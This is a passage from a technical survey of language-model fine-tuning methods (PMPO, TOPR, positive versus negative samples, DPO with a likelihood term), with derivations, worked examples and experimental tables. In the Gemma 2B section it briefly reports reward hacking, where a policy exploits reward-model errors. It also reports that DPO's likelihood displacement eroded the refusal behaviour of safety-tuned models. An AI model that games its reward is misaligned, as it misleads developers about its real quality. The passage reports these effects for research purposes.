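The bad outputs cancel, leaving ordinary likelihood training on the good ones. Bad outputs can add information only if the KL term uses more than those same samples. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the two models over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled output, then sum the results. This includes many tokens that the reference model could have chosen but didn't. They list the need for a good KL estimate as a limitation of the method.

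### The combined loss

The likelihood objective for the good outputs and the one for the bad outputs are two estimates of the same quantity, so PMPO takes a weighted sum. Training minimises

loss = −α E_good[ log π(y) ] + (1 − α) E_bad[ log π(y) ] + β KL(π_ref‖π)

The coefficient α sets how much each kind of feedback counts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest 0.5 when both are equally reliable. More weight on bad outputs requires a larger β, and the derivation gives β = (1 − α)/(1 − p). These were the default settings in their experiments, beside the derived values for a failure rate of one half:

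| Training data | α | β used | Derived β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad outputs only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined setting uses β = 0.5, half the derived value. An output can rank in the top half of one group and the bottom half of another, so at this β its net weight is negative only if it ranks in the top half less than a quarter of the time. The loss still has no lower bound for those outputs.

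With checked answers and α = 0.5, the first update is ½(ḡ₊ − ḡ₋), the same contrast between correct and wrong answers as in GRPO. The two updates have the same length if half the answers are correct. If only one of eight is correct, GRPO's coefficient falls to 0.33, while PMPO's stays at 0.5.

PMPO can also use a group in which every answer is wrong, whereas such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Abdolmaleki and colleagues see this as an advantage on hard coding and math problems. But the average update from failures alone is ∇p/(1 − p), which is tiny if the policy almost never succeeds, so most of what such a group contributes is sampling noise.

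### Differences from DPO and IPO

DPO needs a good and a bad output for the same prompt. PMPO accepts any number of either, so some prompts can have only bad outputs.

PMPO's weights are also constant, whereas DPO's shrink as the margin grows, so in PMPO only the KL term can stop a bad output's probability from falling. The KL term also rises if all the judged outputs become less likely by the same factor, a change that leaves DPO's loss the same.

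PMPO is closer to IPO. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that for pairs sampled from the reference model and α = 0.5, the two losses have the same likelihood terms up to a constant factor and differ only in the regulariser. PMPO penalises the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference model's outputs, and IPO penalises the variance of the same log-ratio. Near the reference model the two penalties are almost interchangeable, because the KL divergence is about half the variance. Far from it, the variance grows with the square of a bad output's log-ratio, while the KL divergence grows linearly. The likelihood term that pushes bad outputs down is also linear in the log-ratio, so IPO's loss has a minimum for any positive β, but PMPO's has one only if β is large enough.

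### Control tasks and the KL coefficient

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first trained policies to minimise standard mathematical test functions, and all three versions of PMPO worked, including the one that used only bad samples. They then tested PMPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to walk, run or handle objects. A second network estimated the long-term reward of each action. They sampled four actions per state from the policy and counted the two with the highest estimates as good. PMPO matched or beat MPO on these tasks.

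The experiments tested β = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. With only good actions, β made little difference. With only bad actions, learning required β above 1, and performance could collapse quickly without the KL term. With both good and bad actions, the policy could learn over a wider range of β values, but it generally needed β above 0.5 for the best results.

This result agrees fairly well with the derivation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say on their conference poster that learning from bad outputs should require a β of at least 1, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. When β is below 1, the total weight on the log-probabilities is negative, so training pushes the policy away from its own samples overall. The sweep is better evidence for the theory than the final scores, because it tests a prediction that could have failed.

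DPO did well with actions divided into discrete bins. With continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, it needed a β of 20 and learned slowly. For both methods, using only the best and worst of the four actions gave similar results to using all four.

### Robot stacking

The stacking experiment tested PMPO on data that DPO can't use, because each situation had only one action, labelled good or bad. A simulated robot arm had to stack objects using camera images. The researchers trained a value network on 140,000 recorded episodes from an earlier reinforcement learning run, then used it to label the actions in the first 40,000. They left the rest unlabelled.

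| Training loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| Good actions, bad actions and imitation | 93 |

Imitation serves as the KL term here. The probabilities of the policies that produced the data were unavailable, so KL(π_ref‖π) was estimated from the recorded actions. Apart from a constant, that estimate is the ordinary imitation loss.

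They acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect of negative data strong. The labelled part contained few good actions, which limited the gains from imitating them. The unlabelled part was large, and every known bad action was also in the imitation data, where it did harm until the penalty cancelled it. The results show that labels on failures alone can rescue a contaminated dataset. Labels on good actions added 16 points when the bad actions were penalized, compared with 2 when they weren't. The results don't show how large the gain would be on data that wasn't arranged this way.

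The table also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to delete the labelled bad actions and imitate the rest. The penalty with the derived coefficient has the same target, by the cancellation above. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether a negative weight did anything that deletion wouldn't have done.

### Gemma 2B

For the language experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In each of about 4,000 steps, the model wrote four answers per prompt for 128 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked each prompt's answers, and the top two counted as good.

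Training on both good and bad answers raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and PMPO was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst answers. Training on bad answers alone also worked if β was high enough. GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to new prompts over those of the original Gemma.

Later in training, GPT-4's preference for the PMPO models dropped. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The version trained on both kinds of feedback reached this point first. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim about speed, because they measured the faster learning with the same imperfect reward model. The KL term may have offered little protection, because the researchers regularly replaced the reference model with a newer policy.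 The term therefore limited how far the policy moved between replacements, but the policy's total distance from the original Gemma could keep growing. The model is small and old, and beating its untuned version is a weak test, so the result is little evidence of how PMPO would compare with current methods.

### Later work on learning from failures

The most prominent use of PMPO since then is in Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft from recorded games (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The system first learns to simulate the game, then trains its policy with PMPO inside the simulation. It counts an action as good if its advantage is at least zero and otherwise ignores the advantage's size, so tasks with different reward scales get equal weight.

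Hafner and colleagues set α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, and they reversed the KL direction to KL(π‖π_ref) to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. The reversal removes the derivation's protection, because this divergence can't bound the penalty. Training was still robust, probably because the actions came from the current policy. Once a bad action becomes unlikely, it rarely reappears in the data, so the penalty on it stops.

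Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had done from recorded data alone. It did better than the same agent without reinforcement learning, especially on the harder goals. This comparison supports training in simulation, but it doesn't show that PMPO was better for this than another reinforcement learning loss.

Evidence that language models can learn from failures alone has come mostly from other methods. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics with updates from wrong answers only. This raised the chance that at least one of k sampled answers was correct for every k up to 256, and the results often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy with a single sample but lowered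 the chance of success at large k, because the answers became less varied.

This difference must come from the training process, for example from the small number of answers per update, rather than from the objective. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the positive part of the objective maximises the total probability of correct answers and the negative part minimises that of wrong ones. These probabilities sum to one, so both parts have the same gradient on average. In training, however, a positive update reinforces whichever correct answers the model happened to produce, which could narrow its range over time. The negative part is also bounded without a KL term, because it penalises a probability, which can't fall below zero, whereas PMPO penalises a log-probability.

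Some bad outputs also seem more useful than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had more influence than obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers alone hardly lowered the likelihood of the plausible mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) acts on this finding by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. PMPO weights every bad output in a set equally, so plausible mistakes count for more only if the reference model produces them more often.

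A constant α may not be ideal either. Wang and colleagues measured whether the positive and negative parts of an update each move a model towards the answers it will give at the end of training. In DPO with Pythia-2.8B, on prompts from outside the training set, the negative part at first moved the model away from those answers and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part mainly offset the positive one, which may help the model keep exploring. Varying the strength of the negative part during training improved results in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. They didn't test PMPO, and the measurement treats the final answers as the target whether or not they are good. (Other ways to limit the penalty, by changing the baseline or the weights on bad samples, come up in the next section.)

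## Tapered off-policy REINFORCE: keeping or dropping bad samples

PMPO limits its penalty on bad outputs with a KL term, so the developer has to choose a coefficient and keep a reference model loaded. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes TOPR, which trains on good and bad samples without a KL term. A bad sample starts with its full negative weight, which shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce that output.

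### A penalty without a limit

Suppose good outputs have a reward of 1 and bad ones a reward of −1, and all of them come from a fixed distribution μ. If a developer applies REINFORCE to these data as though the current policy had produced them, training maximises

Σ_good μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum has a maximum because a log-probability can't exceed zero, but the second can grow without limit. Cutting a bad output's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to −log π(y), and so does every further hundredfold cut. The first cut raises the expected reward by at most 0.02 and the second by at most 0.0002, because so little probability is left to remove. The gradient doesn't reflect this, so a single bad output can keep changing the shared parameters long after its probability is too low to noticeably affect the expected reward.

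On-policy training avoids the problem because an output with a probability of 0.01% appears about once in 10,000 samples, whereas its frequency in a stored dataset stays fixed throughout training.

The three-output example shows that the damage occurs even when the data start out on-policy. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B and C have a reward of −1, and the dataset contains them in their starting proportions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The first update is (0.28, −0.24), twice the original policy gradient because the reward gap is now 2. If training continues on the same data in small steps, the objective goes to infinity, but the success rate, which is A's probability, rises from 0.20 to about 0.35 and then falls towards zero. This happens because the penalty on C dominates and keeps lowering θ₂, on which A also depends. B doesn't depend on θ₂, so it ends up with all the probability, although it is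 also a bad output.

A baseline can prevent this only by no longer penalizing the bad samples. A baseline c gives good samples a weight of 1 − c and bad ones a weight of −(1 + c). Lowering c adds a pull towards the data, as in the first section, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that the objective generally has an upper limit only once c falls to −1, where the bad samples have no weight.

The developer could delete the bad samples, which gives the rejection-sampling fine-tuning described earlier. This is stable, and in the example it eventually gives A all the probability. But it discards most of the generated text when the policy usually fails. It also favours easy questions, because a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many training examples as one it solves 10% of the time.

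### Shrinking the weight of a bad sample

TOPR's average update is

Σ_good μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ_bad μ(y) min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Good samples have the same weight as in reward-weighted likelihood. Each bad sample also carries the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. The table compares the weight of a bad sample with a reward of −1 under four methods, treating the whole output as one action and using the common PPO clipping limit of 0.2:

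| π(y)/μ(y) | REINFORCE | PPO | TOPR | Good samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

When the ratio is below 1, μ(y) cancels and the bad output contributes the same amount as it would in on-policy training. Its term in the objective is then −π(y), which can't rise above zero. Cutting its probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 0.0099 to the objective instead of 4.6. The paper proves that the whole objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on bad samples, however small, would remove that limit.

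TOPR omits the importance ratio for good samples because it would slow learning where learning is most useful. If the probability of a good output has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, an importance-weighted update would give it a weight of 0.01, while TOPR gives it full weight. The good samples contribute r(y)(1 + log(π(y)/μ(y))), the same lower bound on expected reward that Qin and Springenberg used. When the reward is negative, the formula gives an upper bound instead. Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily increase the expected reward, so the two kinds of sample need different treatment.

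With a fully flexible policy, TOPR has the same optimum as training on good samples alone. The bad samples' terms in the objective are largest when those outputs have zero probability, and maximizing the likelihood of the good samples already gives them zero. In the three-output example, both methods end with all the probability on A. Any advantage of TOPR must therefore come from the path training takes, the model's limited flexibility, or how well the trained model generalizes to new prompts.

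### The baseline as a mixing ratio

The baseline's more useful role in TOPR is to set the balance between good and bad samples. If a fraction p of the data is good, the good samples' share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / ( p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) )

In a dataset that is half good, a baseline of 0.8 reduces the good samples' share to 10%. In a dataset that is 10% good, a baseline of −0.8 raises their share to 50%. The conventional baseline is the average reward, which is 2p − 1 here and always makes the share 50%.

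The researchers built two datasets of 50,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, one with 10% correct solutions and one with 50%, and varied the baseline on each. Accuracy was highest when correct solutions had 10–20% of the weight, whatever their actual share of the dataset, and dropped markedly when they had more than 50%. The researchers found the same optimum on harder competition problems. Choosing samples to give correct solutions a particular share of the weight worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline to do so.

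The best baselines were thus well above the average reward in the data. Arnal and colleagues had found that such baselines make plain off-policy REINFORCE collapse. TOPR can use them because its penalty on a bad output shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce that output.

The paper suggests that a low share of good samples helps by putting more of the total weight on hard questions, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the researchers picked the correct solutions at random from all the correct ones, and the wrong solutions at random from all the wrong ones, then at the start of training the average update for each question points along the gradient of its success rate, whatever the baseline. The baseline changes the size of the update by the same factor for every question, so it can shift the balance towards hard questions only after the policy has moved away from the model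 that wrote the solutions.

### Results for TOPR

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The model generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem, then trained on them in a single pass with no KL penalty.

On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs had no readable answer. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than both but fell well short of TOPR. Training on good samples alone was stable, but it was substantially less accurate than TOPR and left more questions with almost no correct solutions. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

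Some of this gain came from better formatting. A solution counted as correct only if it stated its answer in a fixed form, and of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced unreadable answers. The effect was stronger when the researchers trained the model to check other solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while its share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as errors, accuracy on the readable ones still rose from about 50% to 72%, so formatting explains only part of the improvement.

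In other tests, applying the capped ratio to good samples as well as bad ones gave much worse results when good samples had little weight, because training lowered the probability of correct solutions along with wrong ones and couldn't recover them. When good samples had more weight, the two versions performed about equally, though the one with ratios on all samples peaked slightly higher. Ordinary importance sampling, which has no cap, matched TOPR under the default settings, but its gradients kept growing. With the limit on gradient size raised from 1 to 100 and data containing 60% failures, TOPR still improved the model, while ordinary importance sampling made it worse, raising the share of solutions with bad reasoning from 12% to 31%.

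They also trained in repeated rounds, generating new solutions each time. In one version they kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This version reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions.

TOPR needs μ(y), which is available only if a known model generated the data, and the experiments used only such data. The ratio is computed over the whole output, so small changes in token probabilities multiply. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 500-token solution by 1%, the ratio falls to 0.007 and the penalty almost disappears. The experiments limited solutions to 512 tokens. Current reasoning models generate far longer outputs, so a much smaller change per token would turn TOPR into training on good samples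 alone.

### Successes only, failures only or both

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether methods need negative weights. They classified methods by whether each one samples from the current policy and whether it lowers the likelihood of some outputs. PPO and REINFORCE do both. DPO and IPO lower the likelihood of some outputs but don't sample from the current policy, repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning do the reverse, and likelihood training on stored preferred answers does neither.

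They compared representative methods on bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Methods with either feature generally did better than offline likelihood training, and the two features had complementary benefits. But when the best answers were already likely under the reference model, offline likelihood training worked well without either feature.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. Likelihood training pushes the model to cover all the good answers, whereas the other methods can quickly concentrate on some of them. The experiments predate current reasoning models, but the condition for the exception is still useful because it depends on where the good answers lie, not on model size.

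Zhu and colleagues separated the two signals more directly in the Qwen experiments mentioned in the previous section. They trained on 7,500 MATH problems, sampled eight answers per problem from the current policy, and updated the model on only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both. They then measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

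| Training | MATH, 1 answer | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
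| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The model trained only on correct answers scored highest on two of the three tests when it gave one answer per problem, but it scored below the untrained model on all three when it gave 256. With 256 answers, the model trained on wrong answers matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23. It solved two more problems than the untrained model on AIME, which has only 30.

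The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers alone raised its single-answer accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model reaches with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, while training on correct answers brought no improvement. These results suggest that penalties can bring out an ability a model already has, but both models come from the same family, which is known for strong reasoning before any such training.

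The difference between the two signals lies in individual updates. Suppose a model can continue a solution with X or Y, both correct, or with Z, which is wrong. A policy-gradient update changes their logits as follows:

| | X, correct | Y, correct | Z, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Change after rewarding X | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Change after rewarding Y | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
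| Change after penalising Z | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Averaged over samples from the policy, the rewards and the penalties both give (+0.10, +0.06, −0.16). But each reward raises the probability of one correct continuation and lowers that of the other, and the one that becomes more probable is more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. A penalty on Z raises the probability of both. Over many noisy updates, rewards can therefore eliminate correct alternatives that penalties would preserve. In the experiments, output diversity fell rapidly when the model trained on correct answers and stayed close to its original level when it trained on wrong ones.

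The apparent conflict with Tajwar and colleagues, who describe likelihood training as the method that covers all the good answers, comes from a difference in training data. Likelihood training on a fixed dataset reproduces the proportions in the data, but when the policy repeatedly generates its own training data, chance differences between correct answers accumulate.

Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates that only penalized wrong answers. Adding correct answers at one-tenth weight, as in the last row of the results, avoided the decline.

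### Down-weighting correct answers in GRPO

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea within GRPO in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*. When a GRPO group has both correct and wrong answers, GRPO gives equal total weight to each kind. If a group contains X and Z from the table above, their combined update leaves Y's logit unchanged. With the weight on X cut to one-tenth, the update to the logits of X, Y and Z is about (+0.55, +0.27, −0.82), so Y's rises too. Yu and colleagues argue that the equal weights hold back exploration of correct answers the model didn't sample.

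They multiplied or divided the advantages of correct answers by ten and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. Multiplying them reduced the variety of outputs fastest and did not improve on GRPO. Dividing them gave better pass@k than GRPO on all three tests in the table above, and roughly matched the untrained model at 256 answers. Dividing by ten gives correct answers one-eleventh (9%) of the total weight. This is close to the best share in the TOPR experiments, although TOPR used stored data and a different model.

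Dividing the correct answers' advantages by ten also makes the updates smaller. For large groups, it multiplies a prompt's average update by 0.1 + 0.9p, where p is the success rate. This factor is 0.19 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.91 for one it solves 90% of the time, so some of the preserved variety could come from changing the model less on hard prompts. Yu and colleagues tested whether variety alone was enough by encouraging it directly until it matched the level seen with the smaller advantages. Performance got worse and the outputs became repetitive.

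Their results also support the warning about stability, since strong down-weighting could make training collapse when confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. Their own method starts with reduced weights on correct answers and restores them as the average reward rises. It also shifts the emphasis from easy to hard problems during training. Added to GRPO, it raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and pass@256 from 95.0% to 96.5%. Tested separately, the shift toward hard problems mainly helped with single answers, while the reduced weight on correct answers mainly helped when many answers were sampled.

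The paper partially replicates the earlier finding. Its GRPO runs with changed weights are a new test, but its figures for the method that gives correct answers one-tenth weight are almost identical to those of Zhu and colleagues, so they can't count as a second measurement.

Wang and colleagues compared each part of the loss with the model's final answers and found evidence against always preferring penalties. When they trained Llama models only on outputs to be forgotten, the penalty consistently pointed towards the final answers, but in combined training it often didn't.

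A part's agreement with the final answers was a poor guide to its usefulness. In DPO, removing the penalty early in training or the positive part later lowered the win rate, even though each pointed away from the final answers at that stage. This is good evidence that the two parts restrain each other. Some penalty schedules improved results, which shows that constant equal weights aren't always best. These schedules differed between methods, so they don't establish a single better ratio.

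Training a model to imitate wrong answers can also be useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* cites a 2026 result by Tian and colleagues, who found that training directly on incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many good steps, and penalizing the whole solution lowers the probability of those steps too.

### When good samples are enough

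The case for likelihood training on good samples is strongest when the model already produces them fairly often, the developer can generate new data in rounds, and users will see only one answer. The method's objective has an upper limit, and it needs no probabilities from the model that produced the data. It was competitive at a single attempt with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did not improve Qwen3-4B. The TOPR experiments are further evidence against it in this setting, because training on failures as well substantially improved single-answer accuracy. However, those experiments used stored data, and many of the failures were format errors that a penalty can easily correct.

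How much a model can learn from a success or a failure depends on how often it fails. In the three-output example, where the policy fails 80% of the time, the variance of a single-sample gradient estimate is more than three times as high with failures alone as with successes alone. When failures are common, each one carries little information and the rare successes matter most, which is why TOPR keeps successes at full weight. Once successes are common, good-only training spends most of its updates on problems the model has already solved, and the few remaining failures become more informative because they show what it still gets wrong. One of the GRPO schedules of Wang and colleagues accordingly strengthens the penalty as more groups become entirely correct.

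Whether a penalty is safe depends on the age and origin of the data. On fresh samples, the penalty shrinks as the bad output becomes rare. On stored samples from a known model, TOPR can use its ratio to shrink the penalty in a similar way. If people or an unknown model wrote the outputs, the developer can't compute that ratio and has to drop the failures or limit the penalty in another way, such as with PMPO's KL term or a contrastive loss. However, a contrastive loss can also lower the probability of the preferred output.

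Penalties have the clearest advantage when variety matters, for example when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and Qwen models, and the results depend on what the model could do before training. A penalty shifts probability to other outputs in proportion to the probability the model already assigns them, so it can't teach a solution that the model almost never produces.

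## Preference optimisation with an added likelihood term on the preferred output

A contrastive loss can fall while the preferred and dispreferred outputs both lose probability, as long as the dispreferred one loses more. In the three-output example, a small step along (0, 1), the update that contrasts A with B, changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −0.6, −1.6 and +0.4 per unit of step size. The margin of A over B grows by 1 per unit, but A, the only correct output, becomes less likely.

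*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The most common remedy is to add a likelihood term to the DPO loss. This term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred output.

### Displacement between similar outputs

The example works like the last layer of a language model, which computes each token's logit from the token's unembedding vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. In the example, the features are the unembeddings and θ is the hidden vector. Contrasting A with B moves θ along the difference between their features, (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). The component A and B share cancels, and C's logit rises the most because its features are (0, 2).

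Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used answers of one token each. The preferred token lost probability in every case. These are some of the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred, dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
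|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but one from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. In earlier explanations, the cause was long outputs or conflicts between many training examples, but this experiment had neither.

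For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors along the preferred output and H₋ the sum along the dispreferred one. The score is

H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

and a higher score predicts more displacement. The same formula with gradients in place of hidden vectors gives 1.45 − 0.85 = 0.6 for A and B, which is exactly what A loses per unit step.

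In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two outputs did not predict displacement. The score partly measures length, because hidden vectors almost always have positive inner products with each other. A dispreferred output that is much longer than the preferred one therefore gets a high score even if the two have little in common.

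Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of outputs that each model had generated. For over 70% of the prompts, both outputs were refusals, so the two were very similar. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Penalties on unlikely outputs

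The preferred output can also lose probability when outputs share no parameters. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the way a softmax rescales probabilities. Suppose every output has its own logit and a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of output l. To first order, the log-probability of any other output i changes by

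η [ π(i) + π(l) − Σ_j π(j)² ]

The most likely output always gains, unless it is the penalised one, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. An output with a small probability gains only if the penalised output is likely enough to make up the difference. With a confident model and a rare penalised output, nearly everything else loses:

| | Most likely output | Alternative | Penalised output |
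|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one step with η = 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The penalised output started with a probability of only 0.01, yet the alternative's probability fell by about 0.05. If the alternative is the preferred output, DPO's positive weight on it has to overcome this drop.

This qualifies the earlier finding that penalties preserve variety. In the example with the continuations X, Y and Z, a penalty on Z raised both X and Y, but Z had a probability of 0.2. Penalising an output protects the alternatives when the model often produces that output, as it usually does with fresh samples. But stored outputs from people or other models may be very unlikely under the policy from the start.

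Ren and Sutherland tracked many variations on the preferred and dispreferred outputs during off-policy DPO and found that none gained probability. The probabilities fell more steeply after longer supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model's distribution more peaked. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that also take images as input. In those models, it occurs when the dispreferred outputs are already easy to reject, because DPO's sigmoid factor often doesn't shrink their gradients enough.

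Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing is one reason why on-policy sampling works better. On-policy sampling produces dispreferred outputs that are more likely under the model, which weakens the squeezing effect, but it also tends to produce pairs of similar outputs. It isn't a complete solution, since the refusal pairs came from the models themselves.

### A range of useful coefficients

With a likelihood term, the loss becomes

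DPO loss − α log π(y_w)

In the example, training on A alone makes B more likely too, but adding the two updates gives a better result than either one:

| Update | Direction | log π(A) | log π(B) | log π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast A with B | (0, 1) | −0.60 | −1.60 | +0.40 |
| Likelihood of A | (0.7, −0.6) | +0.85 | +1.45 | −0.45 |
| Sum | (0.7, 0.4) | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

If the likelihood update has weight c and the contrastive update has weight 1, log π(A) changes by −0.6 + 0.85c and log π(B) by −1.6 + 1.45c. So π(A) rises and π(B) falls only if c is between about 0.71 and 1.10. Below this range both fall, and above it both rise.

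Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derived the general form of this calculation. (They are a different group from the ones behind InfoNCA and the work on sampling.) Almost any preference loss gives the preferred output some weight w₊ and the dispreferred one a weight −w₋. With g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the changes per unit step are

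preferred: w₊ ‖g₊‖² − w₋ g₊·g₋

dispreferred: w₊ g₊·g₋ − w₋ ‖g₋‖²

The inner product g₊·g₋ is usually positive in fine-tuning. The preferred output then rises and the dispreferred one falls if

g₊·g₋ / ‖g₊‖² < w₊/w₋ < ‖g₋‖² / g₊·g₋

For A and B the limits on w₊/w₋ are 1.71 and 2.10. Since w₊/w₋ is 1 + c, this gives the same range for c as before. The upper limit is 1/ρ² times the lower one, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Here ρ is 0.90, so the factor is 1.23. If ρ were 0.99, the factor would be only 1.02. A suitable ratio exists unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, but the range is narrowest for very similar outputs, which are also the most prone to displacement.

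At the start of training, the contrastive weight in DPO is β/2, so with β = 0.5 the coefficient α has to be between 0.18 and 0.28. With α = 1, the probability of B rises from 0.10 to about 0.22 before it starts to fall. If A wins every comparison and training continues for long enough, A ends up with all the probability for any positive α, because the loss approaches zero only as A's probability approaches 1. The coefficient then determines the path, so it affects the result only if training stops early, as it normally does.

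### Reasoning with and without the term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence for the likelihood term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and they included the human-written solution so that every problem had at least one correct solution. They then paired correct solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem, and trained the model on DPO plus the likelihood term. The new model generated the pairs for the next round.

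These are the accuracies after one round of training, for a single answer per problem:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Likelihood of human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Likelihood of the model's correct solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Likelihood of correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

With the same training pairs, adding the likelihood term raised DPO's accuracy by 11.3 points. Supervised training before DPO did not substitute for the term, and the combined method did equally well with or without that stage. Three more rounds raised accuracy to 81.6%. Two rounds gave 78.0%, while a single round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8%, so the improvement came partly from new samples. After all the rounds, accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on the harder MATH problems and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of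 science questions.

The log-probabilities followed the same pattern as in the example. Correct solutions became less likely under DPO alone and more likely with the added term. Under likelihood training alone, the log-probabilities of wrong solutions rose almost as much as those of correct ones, just as B's rises when the model trains on A. The scores are old, but the comparison isolates the effect of the likelihood term because the model and the pairs were the same.

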